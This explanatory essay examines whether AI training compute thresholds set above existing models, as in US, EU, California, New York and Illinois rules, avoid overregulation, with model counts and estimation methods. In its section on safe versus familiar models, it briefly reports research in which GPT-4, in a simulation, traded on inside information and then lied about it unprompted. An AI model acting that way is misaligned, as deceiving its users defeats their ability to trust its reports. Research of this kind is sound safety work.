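# Whether compute thresholds aimed at future models avoid overregulating existing AI systems

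## What is a training compute threshold, and where have laws drawn the line?

A training compute threshold is an amount of computation used to decide which artificial intelligence (AI) models a rule covers. The rule imposes legal duties on a developer only if training the model took more computation than the threshold. These duties may include notifying a government, testing the model for dangerous abilities or publishing a safety plan. Training gives a model its abilities by running a large body of data through it and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes.

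Governments began to use compute thresholds in October 2023, and most have chosen one of two figures. The European Union chose 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). The US government chose 10^26, ten times as many, and California, New York and Illinois later adopted the same number. No known model had reached the US threshold when it was set, so the duties would apply to no general-purpose system then in use, only to later ones whose abilities nobody yet knew. Supporters see this as a safeguard against overregulation, meaning duties whose burden exceeds the harm they are likely to prevent. Critics reply that a lower threshold wouldn't overburden anyone either, because few models cross it and only well-resourced firms train them.

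### Counting the operations

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Most AI training today consists of such operations, but chips can also calculate with whole numbers, so American laws count "integer or floating-point operations". The EU's rule mentions only floating-point operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) advises the EU to adopt the broader wording so that a change in chip design would not undermine the rule.

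A FLOP count is a total, like the distance a car has driven, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of the Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, it would perform about 1.9 x 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^26 would take roughly ten thousand of these chips a year, and longer in practice, since chips do not sustain their rated speed. Even specialists mix up the two measures. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, defines FLOPs as operations "per second", although the thresholds it compares are all totals.

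Nobody has to meter the chips to get a usable figure. For a language model of the standard design, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 x N x D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. The factor of 6 comes from the work that each parameter requires for each token. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much, another four. (Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any given token, and for these N is that fraction.)

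Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in July 2024, shows how the estimate works. It has about 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 x (4.05 x 10^11) x (1.56 x 10^13) ≈ 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold and well under half the American one, so the model would still fall between them if the estimate were wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method of measurement existed, but they did not think the details critical, and this tolerance is one reason. The largest training runs were growing about fourfold every year, so small differences in method would affect coverage only for the few models that landed close to a threshold.

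Which operations count toward the total matters more. Pre-training, the long initial run on a vast body of data, has traditionally taken most of the compute. Post-training then adjusts the model through fine-tuning on selected examples or reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training reinforces behavior that scores well. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They point out that fine-tuning usually adds around 1 percent to the total, and up to about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model. They also warn that outside developers fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring each version again would bring a large number of firms under the rules.

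Legislators instead chose a wider count. A recital of the EU AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. The wider count has held up better, partly because post-training can matter a great deal: Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Since they wrote, leading developers have also put far more computation into reinforcement learning, so the 1 percent figure is probably a poor guide to current models.

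### Why regulators use compute

Regulators care about risk, but nobody can measure the risk of a model that does not yet exist. Compute serves as a substitute because of scaling laws, the patterns found in experiments in which a model's loss (the size of its errors when it predicts data) falls along a fairly smooth curve as training compute grows. Models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage because people misuse them, because they pursue aims their developers did not intend, or because more people rely on them.

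Each step in this chain holds only roughly. On some tasks, models have become worse with scale before they became better. Abilities can appear to jump while loss declines gradually. The harm a capable model does also depends on other things, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals or power grids withstand an attack. Heim and Koessler favor compute thresholds but call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. They add that scaling laws are observations about past models and may not hold under future training methods.

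Lawmakers accept a crude measure because it has practical advantages. The most important is that a rule based on compute can apply before training starts, while tests of a model's capabilities have to wait until there is a model to test. A large training run occupies tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars, so developers calculate the total compute in advance. A compute rule can therefore require, for instance, that a developer protect the model against theft during training.

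Compute is also hard to fake. A developer can tune a model to score low on a particular test without making it much weaker, but with a given training method, less compute means a less capable model. Over the years, better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

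Finally, the cost of training rises with compute. Heim and Koessler calculate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million. They assume that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they consider rather optimistic, and they exclude salaries and all computation other than the final large run. A compute threshold is therefore also a rough spending threshold, which a university laboratory or small start-up will rarely cross by accident, at least at current chip prices.

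### What happens when a model crosses the line

A model that passes a compute threshold normally faces scrutiny, but the threshold alone does not determine which safeguards the model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) assigns that decision to capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before it counts as too dangerous to release without further protection. Under this scheme, compute identifies the models worth examining, and the developer then tests what those models can do, for example whether they would give real help to someone building a biological weapon. If a model reaches the capability threshold, the developer must add safeguards before going ahead. The paper argues that it would be better in principle to compare estimated risk with an acceptable level, as aviation and nuclear regulators do, but that risk estimates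 for AI are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for such decisions.

Regulators in other fields use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, on the reasoning that users are easy to count and their number is a fair sign of where harm could be serious. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before doing a full ecological assessment.

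If a threshold works purely as a filter, it limits overregulation because a harmless model that crosses it only has to be examined. Heim and Koessler would go further and let developers drop precautions, such as heightened security, once tests show that a model does not need them. The EU AI Act similarly lets a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 present evidence that it poses no systemic risk. But the Act also requires developers above the line to reduce systemic risks and secure their models, which goes beyond scrutiny. Heim and Koessler think these duties fit their scheme only if the detailed rules vary them according to test results. They also hold that, in general, stricter duties call for a higher threshold.

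### Below, at or above the frontier

Heim and Koessler distinguish possible thresholds by how far they are from the frontier. The term usually refers to the most capable models of the day, but they identify the frontier by training compute. In mid-2024, when they wrote, the largest known training runs used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

A threshold below the frontier, which at that time meant about 10^24, would also have covered models well behind the leaders. It leaves a wide margin of safety in case these models are more dangerous than they seem. It is also the threshold most likely to cover models that pose little risk, burdening both their developers and the officials who must read the reports.

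A threshold set at the 2024 frontier, about 10^25 operations, covers the leading models already on the market. By 2024, some of these models had shown early signs of dangerous abilities. Their developers mostly reported that the abilities fell short of real danger. A threshold at this level lets governments verify those reports and ensure that every leading developer tests for such abilities.

A threshold set above the frontier, which at the time meant 10^26 operations, covers only models that nobody has trained yet, so it focuses on those whose abilities are hardest to predict. But it may leave out models that pose much risk.

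Where each threshold sits relative to the largest training runs depends on the date. The thresholds are fixed, but the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a threshold set at ten times the compute of today's largest run would be reached in about twenty months, without any change in the law.

### The lines in law

The table lists the main thresholds for general-purpose models. Developers often do not publish their models' training compute, so "known" models include those whose compute outside researchers have estimated.

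| Measure | Line | When set | Status in early December 2026 | Above all known models when set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | October 2023 | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Yes |
| EU AI Act | 10^25, as a presumption of systemic risk | In force from August 2024 | In force | No |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million | Passed in August 2024 | Never became law; Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Yes |
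| California SB 53 | 10^26 | September 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026 | No |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | July 2026 | Most provisions take effect January 1, 2027 | No |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. According to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model of that size as of July 2024. The order also set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of organisms. Researchers estimated that one existing model met it, so the order did not apply only to future models. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to update the thresholds regularly, but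 it lasted only fifteen months, so this never became a lasting practice. CSIS describes the 10^26 threshold as still the reference point for most state bills.

The European threshold was never above all existing models, and was not meant to be. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI counts GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, as the first model to reach 10^25. The Act defines the models that concern it as those whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models, and uses 10^25 as evidence that a model belongs in that group. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold. Heim and Koessler read the definition as referring to a group that changes over time, so the Commission would have to raise the number as the leading models grow. The Act allows the Commission to do this, but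 Rijo's account, from October 2026, still gives 10^25. Commission guidelines from July 2025 use a separate, far lower figure of 10^23 to help identify which models count as general-purpose, a status that brings only basic duties on documentation and copyright.

California's first attempt, SB 1047, combined a compute test of more than 10^26 operations with a cost test of more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The cost test was narrower on Heim and Koessler's figures, which put a run just over 10^26 operations at only about $70 million. At a rental price of around $2.60 per chip-hour, that run would have cost about $100 million and the two tests would have coincided. As chips became cheaper, the cost test would have excluded more and more models that passed the compute test.

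SB 53, the law California did adopt, dropped the test of training cost and kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. It reserves its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls it the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from developers of such models. Federal officials had chosen 10^26 in 2023 as a line above the frontier, but the frontier had reached it by the time Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. In May 2026 Epoch AI's list, as CSIS reports it, contained three models above 10^26, all released between February and July 2025: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

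The law's wording suggests that the legislature intended this result, or at least accepted it. The legislature declared that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", which is a reason to exempt less advanced models, but not the leading ones. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definition so that it applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", but changing the threshold requires a new law.

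New York has adopted California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, including the rule that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the compute total. The definition appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a bill amending the state's RAISE Act. An earlier version of the act had a $100 million cost test like that of SB 1047 and a separate category for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model. CSIS links that category to the alarm over DeepSeek-R1, a cheap and capable Chinese model released in January 2025. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier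 AI Developers* (2026).

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the act as largely modeled on the other two, but says it adds mandatory independent audits. The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same compute threshold and the same rule for counting compute. It delays the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor until January 1, 2028.

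A Massachusetts bill that CSIS examined adopts California's test, but a Michigan bill sets its threshold in dollars rather than operations. It would cover developers that spent more than $5 million on computation for a model and more than $100 million on such models over the previous twelve months. That would include cheaper models like DeepSeek-R1, which a threshold of 10^26 operations excludes. All three enacted state laws were still law when the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) surveyed them in October 2026. Their future depends partly on Congress, which the White House urged in March 2026 to override state AI laws in favor of a single federal framework.

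## Why draw the line above every existing model?

When the US government chose 10^26 operations in October 2023, people had been using GPT-4 for seven months without a catastrophe. The argument for sparing such models and covering only larger ones runs as follows:

1. Existing models have shown little risk of extreme harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.
2. Models trained with more compute than any before them may have dangerous abilities that nobody can predict.
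3. Legal duties cost developers money and take up regulators' time.
4. Duties should therefore start above the compute of the largest existing model.

The conclusion also assumes that the burden of covering existing models would outweigh the harm prevented. If those models pose almost no extreme risk, even a modest burden looks excessive. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that the risk is that low, which experts disagreed about from the start.

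*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025), a law journal article, collects the competing views. Sam Altman and his co-authors wrote that the risks of existing models "feel commensurate with other Internet technologies", while later systems might be more powerful than any technology so far. Altman heads OpenAI, which sold existing models. The British government concluded in October 2023 that it could not rule out an existential threat from future models. By contrast, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen suggested in 2022 that AI's documented effects could already make a global catastrophe more likely.

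*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an October 2024 article in the AI newsletter Transformer, makes the first premise more concrete. It argues that someone who asked a model of that time for help with a biological weapon would learn little more than from a Google search, but that later models might give an amateur real help. The article calls such dangers "anticipated" risks, meaning risks from abilities that models lack today but may soon acquire.

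The argument for the third premise is simply that regulating every model would create too much work for too little benefit. More than 200 models had passed 10^23 operations by mid-2024, compared with two in 2017, and a rule covering them all would have required testing each one and reviewing the results. Egan and Heim, whom Pistillo and colleagues quote, warned in 2023 that monitoring every model would yield "too much information to be useful" and burden industry. Transformer adds that measuring danger directly without a compute filter, as some critics want, would force start-ups to pay for expensive tests on models that almost certainly pose no such danger.

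### Where earlier proposals put the line

Pistillo and colleagues argue that where to set a threshold depends on which models the policy is meant to cover, how much compliance costs, and whether other criteria can make the test more precise. They describe two main positions in the debate of 2023 and 2024.

Some proposals set the line at the level of the leading models of the day, as the EU AI Act does. The British government took a similar approach, without a compute figure, at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. It defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and acknowledged that this included the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

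Other proposals called for a threshold of "more training compute than already-deployed systems", but they differed widely on how much more. In April 2023, Jason Matheny of the research organization RAND told a US Senate subcommittee that developers should report training runs above 10^27 operations, nearly fifty times the estimated compute of GPT-4, which had come out the month before. His colleague Jeff Alstott proposed 10^26 to another subcommittee the same year, about five times GPT-4's compute. Hadfield and co-authors, who wanted governments to keep registries of large models, suggested a line "near and slightly above" GPT-4's capabilities. Executive Order 14110 and California's SB 1047 both used 10^26. The EU may have come close to setting a similar threshold, since press reports from late 2023 suggest that an earlier draft put it higher than 10^26.

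The two positions are more similar than they seem. Pistillo and colleagues cite Egan and Heim in support of both, and a threshold slightly above today's best model will cover that model's successor within a year or two. The main difference is whether developers have to do anything about models they already sell.

Proposals also attached very different consequences to similar thresholds. Matheny's 10^27 would only have triggered a report. Moës and Ryan, writing for the think tank The Future Society in September 2023, proposed prohibiting the development of general-purpose models above 10^26 and requiring reporting, registration and audits for smaller ones. A bill drafted by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, classed models above 10^26 as a high concern and would have required developers to get a permit before training them. Miotti and Wasil proposed a moratorium above 10^24, well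 below the compute used to train GPT-4, and the Campaign for AI Safety wanted a ban at the same level.

People who wanted to stop development proposed the lowest thresholds, which suggests that they rejected the first premise. If existing models are already too dangerous, or too close to something dangerous, there is no reason to set the threshold above them. These proposals also contradict the usual advice, which Heim and Koessler share, that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. That advice assumes that most models below the threshold are harmless.

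Pistillo and colleagues reject a threshold below the frontier "at this time" because smaller general-purpose models "have not yet posed extreme risks". They do not choose firmly between a threshold at the frontier and one above it, and they leave the question of how much compute corresponds to dangerous future systems to further research.

### Abilities that appear without warning

The second premise draws on emergence, in which a larger model can suddenly do something that smaller models of the same kind could not. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Early, smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication. At about 2 x 10^22 operations, scores jumped well above chance, and they kept improving with scale. Jason Wei and colleagues, who documented this case in 2022, found similar jumps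 on various other tasks, in different models and at different amounts of compute.

Someone who had tested only the smaller versions would have concluded that this kind of model could not do arithmetic. Samuel Bowman, an AI researcher quoted in the same article, says that a task which defeats one model every time is often one that its successor handles well, even if the only change is a five- to tenfold increase in scale. The American threshold is roughly five times the scale of GPT-4.

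The GPT-3 results show that tests on a small model can be a poor guide to a larger one, but they give no reason to expect a jump at 10^26 FLOP in particular, or to expect that the new ability would be dangerous. The ability in this example was arithmetic, which is harmless, and it appeared at 2 x 10^22 FLOP, one five-thousandth of 10^26.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues raised a deeper objection in 2023, arguing that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is correct. If it gets each digit right half the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5). At 70 percent accuracy per digit the score is 17 percent, at 90 percent it is 59 percent, and at 98 percent it is 90 percent. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score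 stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A test that gave credit for each correct digit would show no jump.

The usual reply is that all-or-nothing scores often measure what people care about. Anderljung and colleagues, whom Pistillo and colleagues quote, give the example of self-driving cars, for which the crash rate is what matters. A mathematical answer is also either right or wrong, and the same holds for many dangerous tasks. A cyberattack that needs five steps in a row fails if any one of them fails, so a model that gets slightly better at each step could go from useless to useful quite quickly.

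This reply shows that jumps matter, but not that they are unpredictable. If the underlying skill grows smoothly, developers could track it in smaller models and forecast when the all-or-nothing score will jump. Heim and Koessler accept that this could work in principle, but point out that finding the right measure to track is hard. Developers can measure progress in arithmetic by counting correct digits, but it is harder to find a gradual measure for the most dangerous abilities, such as helping to create a working pathogen. Pistillo and colleagues note that testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon takes rare expertise and involves information that governments keep secret.

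The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Some important abilities will probably surprise developers, even if a better choice of measure would have revealed them in advance. Pistillo and colleagues claim only this much. They expect forecasts and tests to catch many dangerous abilities before release, and they worry about the ones that are missed. Some may appear only after fine-tuning or better prompting. Others may stay hidden because nobody has yet tried the input that reveals them.

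### If nobody can predict, why this number?

Critics can also use the difficulty of predicting abilities to argue against compute thresholds. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that poor predictions make it impossible to justify any particular threshold. A well-founded threshold would sit where scientists expect a specific risk to appear, but she found no policy that explained the choice of 10^25 or 10^26 over other numbers.

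She thinks scaling laws do not fill the gap, because their record of predicting practical abilities is mixed. Code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other skills have improved erratically. Many published laws rest on fewer than a hundred data points, because each point requires paying to train a model. Policymakers also need forecasts that reach well beyond the largest existing model, where these methods are weakest.

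Hooker supports this with the executive order's lower threshold for biological models. One model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it by a factor of six. She sees no clear sign that it or similar models were riskier than earlier generations, and suggests the government may have set the threshold too low.

Supporters of a high line have a good answer to part of this. The threshold only has to mark the limit of what people have experience with, not the point where danger begins, and the largest existing model provides a definite limit. Transformer proposes that regulators set the line between GPT-4's compute and the amount expected for GPT-5. Every model above it would be tested for dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. If the tests found nothing alarming at that level, regulators would raise the line.

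This reasoning does not justify a fixed number, though. If a statute keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations, it will no longer separate familiar models from unfamiliar ones once the first model trained with that much compute is in general use.

### The objection from present harms

Hooker also objects that a threshold above every model in use leaves those models unexamined, though she writes that they present "considerable risk". Larger models tend to produce more toxic text, for example, and to memorize rare pieces of their training data, which can expose private information. Both effects appear at amounts of compute far below 10^25. She calls such a threshold precautionary because it rests on the belief that future levels of compute will bring new risks. She thinks governments that want to focus their few technical staff on future dangers should at least say which dangers they have in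 mind.

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a short guide for policymakers published the same month, turns the essay into advice. It calls a line above existing models "sensible" if the aim is to deal with possible future risks, but says this approach overlooks the false statements, misinformation, bias and toxic language that existing models already produce. The harm also depends on how people use a model. A mistake by a system searching a historical archive matters less than a mistake by a similar one summarizing hospital patients' notes. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, without considering whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire.

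*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) examines the safety policies of leading AI companies, which concentrate on catastrophic misuse such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It also warns that this focus can draw attention away from existing hazards. An early version of the paper covered only malicious uses. After workshops with outside experts, the researchers widened their definition of intolerable risk to include harms such as large-scale discrimination, which can build up gradually as institutions adopt AI systems for important decisions.

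The standard reply is that a compute threshold is only one rule among many. Heim and Koessler argue that most legal requirements for AI should not depend on training compute. The EU AI Act, for example, bans certain practices and regulates high-risk uses, such as in hiring and education, whatever the size of the model. It also imposes copyright duties on providers of all general-purpose models. Criminal and civil liability law also still apply. Transformer likewise accepts that compute thresholds are a poor tool against racial bias or nonconsensual sexual images, and says those problems need other measures.

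This reply works well where the other rules exist, as they do in the EU. Cohere itself observes that the AI Act can treat a system as high-risk because of its use. The US had no comparable federal statute when the executive order set its threshold, and the courts are an uncertain substitute. According to legal research cited by Pistillo and colleagues, American courts have rarely held anyone liable for software failures, often because nobody was physically injured. The same high threshold therefore leaves more present harms without a remedy in a country with few other AI rules than it does in the EU.

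Cohere also complains that compute thresholds divert company safety teams from tangible problems to "hypothetical and un-evidenced risks". This objection is weaker against a high threshold than a low one, because a threshold that no model has reached requires little work from anyone until a developer plans a larger training run. It also takes very little of regulators' limited time.

The drawback is that regulators get no practice before a model crosses the line, and the first one they have to assess may be the most powerful system ever built. Hooker would prefer to examine roughly the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked on an index of several risk measures. That would bring some existing models under scrutiny every year, and the steady supply of cases would help new government institutes build technical skill.

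### Claims that need checking again

Two claims in the argument describe conditions in 2023 and 2024, so they cannot support a threshold today without newer evidence.

The easier reason to check was that 10^26 lay above every known model, but that stopped being true in February 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a forecasting paper, projects a median of 81 models above that line by the end of 2028. A threshold meant to spare every existing model would now have to be much higher. The three states that have adopted 10^26 since February 2025 need another justification, such as the size of the developers or the risk that the leading models already pose.

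Supporters of the original threshold generally expected it to move. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes the threshold as intended to rise so that it affects only a small number of systems. But in Transformer's account, the increase depends on reassuring test results. A government that raised the threshold simply because many models had crossed it would keep the law narrow without the testing that was supposed to show this was safe.

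The claim that existing models pose little extreme risk is also dated. The comparison with a Google search was about GPT-4 and similar systems, which later models have far surpassed. Pistillo and colleagues limited their statement about smaller models to the time of writing, and noted that some small models already matched much larger ones. The absence of a catastrophe by 2024 cannot settle the empirical question of whether models below the line have since become dangerous.

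Of the remaining premises, the one about emergence is disputed for reasons that do not depend on the year, although better forecasting methods could weaken the case for precaution. The premise about the cost of legal duties has to be assessed separately for each law, because that cost depends on what the law requires and on the resources of the developers it covers.

### Safe, or only familiar?

The argument for leaving existing models alone rests on two reasons that are easy to confuse. The first is that the models are safe, since people have looked for dangerous abilities and found none that matter. The second is that they are familiar. People have used them for a while and nothing terrible has happened.

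Heim and Koessler think a regulator that set the line at 10^26 in 2024 should have done so because it believed that no existing model had worrying abilities, even after fine-tuning and other improvements. That belief depends on test results, for which governments had to rely largely on the developers' own reports.

Wide use of a model is some evidence that it is safe. Millions of users will try things that no test team thought of, and a danger that was easy to trigger would probably have come to light. But wide use is weaker evidence against dangers that only a skilled and malicious person could bring about, since few such people may have tried. Users can also miss behavior that nobody was looking for. In November 2023, nearly eight months after GPT-4's release, the testing organization Apollo Research showed in a simulation that the model could trade on inside information and then lie about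 it, without being told to do either.

Improvements after the original training may also give a familiar model abilities that its users have never seen. To allow for this, regulators could set the threshold lower than the evidence on current models would suggest. Heim and Koessler mention a safety margin of about a factor of ten, which would lower a threshold of 10^26 to 10^25, the European figure.

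The European Commission's reason for its threshold resembles the American one. As quoted by Cohere, the Commission said that the capabilities of models above 10^25 "are not yet well enough understood", but it applied this reasoning to models already on the market. Uncertainty about capabilities can thus support a threshold that covers the most advanced existing models as well as one set above them. The choice depends on how much a government thinks it has learned from the models in use.

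A compute threshold exempts every model trained with less than a given amount of compute, including those nobody has built yet, so it cannot exempt only familiar models. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have had the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that rate had held from October 2023 to December 2026, a developer could now use about 5 x 10^24 operations to match a 2023 model trained with 10^26. This new model could have the abilities that the threshold was meant to catch, but it would still be exempt because models of that size were already familiar in 2023.

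## How many models does each line catch, and how fast does the number grow?

Critics of a high threshold argue that a lower one would burden hardly anyone, because few models cross it. In mid-2025 this was a fair description of the European threshold of 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, whose database is the main public record of training compute, had identified 33 models at or above that level, from 12 developers. Two of them were also above 10^26. The argument does not hold for a threshold as low as 10^23, which at least 324 models had probably passed by May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

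Counts for 2026 are less reliable because the leading developers rarely publish their training compute. Forecasters in 2025 expected the counts to rise steeply if the thresholds stayed the same.

### The count since 2023

The first three rows of the table sort the models on Epoch AI's list by announcement date. That list runs only to mid-2025, so the later rows cover only the American threshold.

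| Date | Models above 10^25 | Developers above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Developers above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 22 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| May 2026 | – | – | 3 | 2 |
| Early December 2026 | – | – | at least 4 | at least 2 |

The first model above 10^26 operations was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated that it used 4.6 x 10^26. The other model above 10^26 in mid-2025 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but its figure of 1.5 x 10^26 was labeled speculative, and Epoch AI thought anything from 5 x 10^25 to 2 x 10^26 was likely.

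The May 2026 row uses the list CSIS reported, which contains GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 had dropped off, and GPT-4.5 was included even though Epoch AI's mid-2025 list puts it at only 6.4 x 10^25. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.5 were both already on the market in mid-2025, so the changes reflect new estimates, not new training runs.

The highest estimate so far is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. On December 2, 2026, Our World in Data, a research publisher that charts Epoch AI's figures, put it at about 9.4 x 10^26 operations. If the three models from May are still estimated to be above 10^26, Astra brings the total to at least four.

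The total in the database may not be much higher than that. Our World in Data reports that the seven highest estimates all belong to OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google. The six below Astra could be older estimates for Grok 4, Grok 3, GPT-4.5, GPT-5, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The estimates for GPT-5, Llama 4 Behemoth and Gemini 1.0 Ultra are below 10^26.

Estimates published since mid-2025 put at least four more models above the European threshold of 10^25: Grok 4, GPT-5, Astra and Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max would make the Chinese company Alibaba the thirteenth developer above the threshold.

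### What the counts leave out

Epoch AI's database includes 1,102 "notable" models, which qualify for reasons such as advancing the state of the art or attracting many users. About half have no compute figure, and Our World in Data notes that many of these are the newest leading models.

A table of leading models that Epoch AI published in August 2026 has no compute figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models of the year. It has figures for two Chinese models from 2026, Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 x 10^24 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 9.7 x 10^24, both below the European threshold. Figures are therefore missing disproportionately for the models most likely to exceed a threshold, so the known counts are probably too low.

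As a result, policy writers have had to use old counts. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) still cited a June 2025 count for the European threshold and said that only a handful of models were thought to be above 10^26.

When developers don't publish a model's total training compute, Epoch AI prefers to estimate it by counting operations from the model's size and training data. Otherwise it may work from the number of chips and the length of training, or from the reported cost. If those are missing too, it can infer compute from test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that would match the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across tests.

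To check this method, Epoch AI hid the true compute of several models and estimated it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B had used 7.9 x 10^24 operations, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 x 10^25. A regulator relying on test scores would have wrongly placed it above the European line. Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which do extra computation when answering questions, so their scores may relate differently to training compute.

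Each record in the database has a confidence label, which Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains as a 90 percent interval. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. The label describes the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and data size, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label suggests.

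Intervals this wide make it hard to tell which side of a nearby threshold a model falls on. Epoch AI estimates GPT-5 at 6.6 x 10^25 and labels the figure "speculative". If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40 percent chance that GPT-5 exceeded 10^26. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose estimate is labeled "likely", the chance of being above 10^25 is close to even. Astra is more clearly above 10^26, since a threefold overestimate would still leave it over that threshold, although a tenfold one would put it just below.

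In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that it thought were below but could not confidently rule out. Including all of those would have raised the count to 55. Developers know how much compute they used, so a law can still work when outsiders are unsure, but the public cannot easily check whether a model should be covered.

### How long a fixed line stays above every model

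A line above existing models stays there only until the largest training run reaches it. Suppose the largest run so far used C operations, and the largest run grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, it will use C x g^t operations. Setting this equal to the threshold T and solving for t gives:

t = ln(T/C) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. When President Biden signed the executive order in October 2023, T was 10^26 and C was about 2 x 10^25, the estimate for GPT-4. With fourfold annual growth:

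t = ln(5) / ln(4) ≈ 1.61 / 1.39 ≈ 1.2 years

A projection from the date of the order put the largest training run at the threshold around the end of 2024. Grok 3 came out in February 2025, so the projection was about two months early.

Some of that accuracy was luck. GPT-4 was already seven months old when the order appeared, and counting from its release would have put the crossing in May 2024, nine months too early. The formula also assumes smooth growth, but the record moves in jumps. Among models with a compute estimate, Gemini 1.0 Ultra raised the record to about 5 x 10^25 in December 2023. No model beat it for fourteen months, until Grok 3 raised the record ninefold. The formula is useful for planning, but a legislature should expect the predicted date to be off by several months or more.

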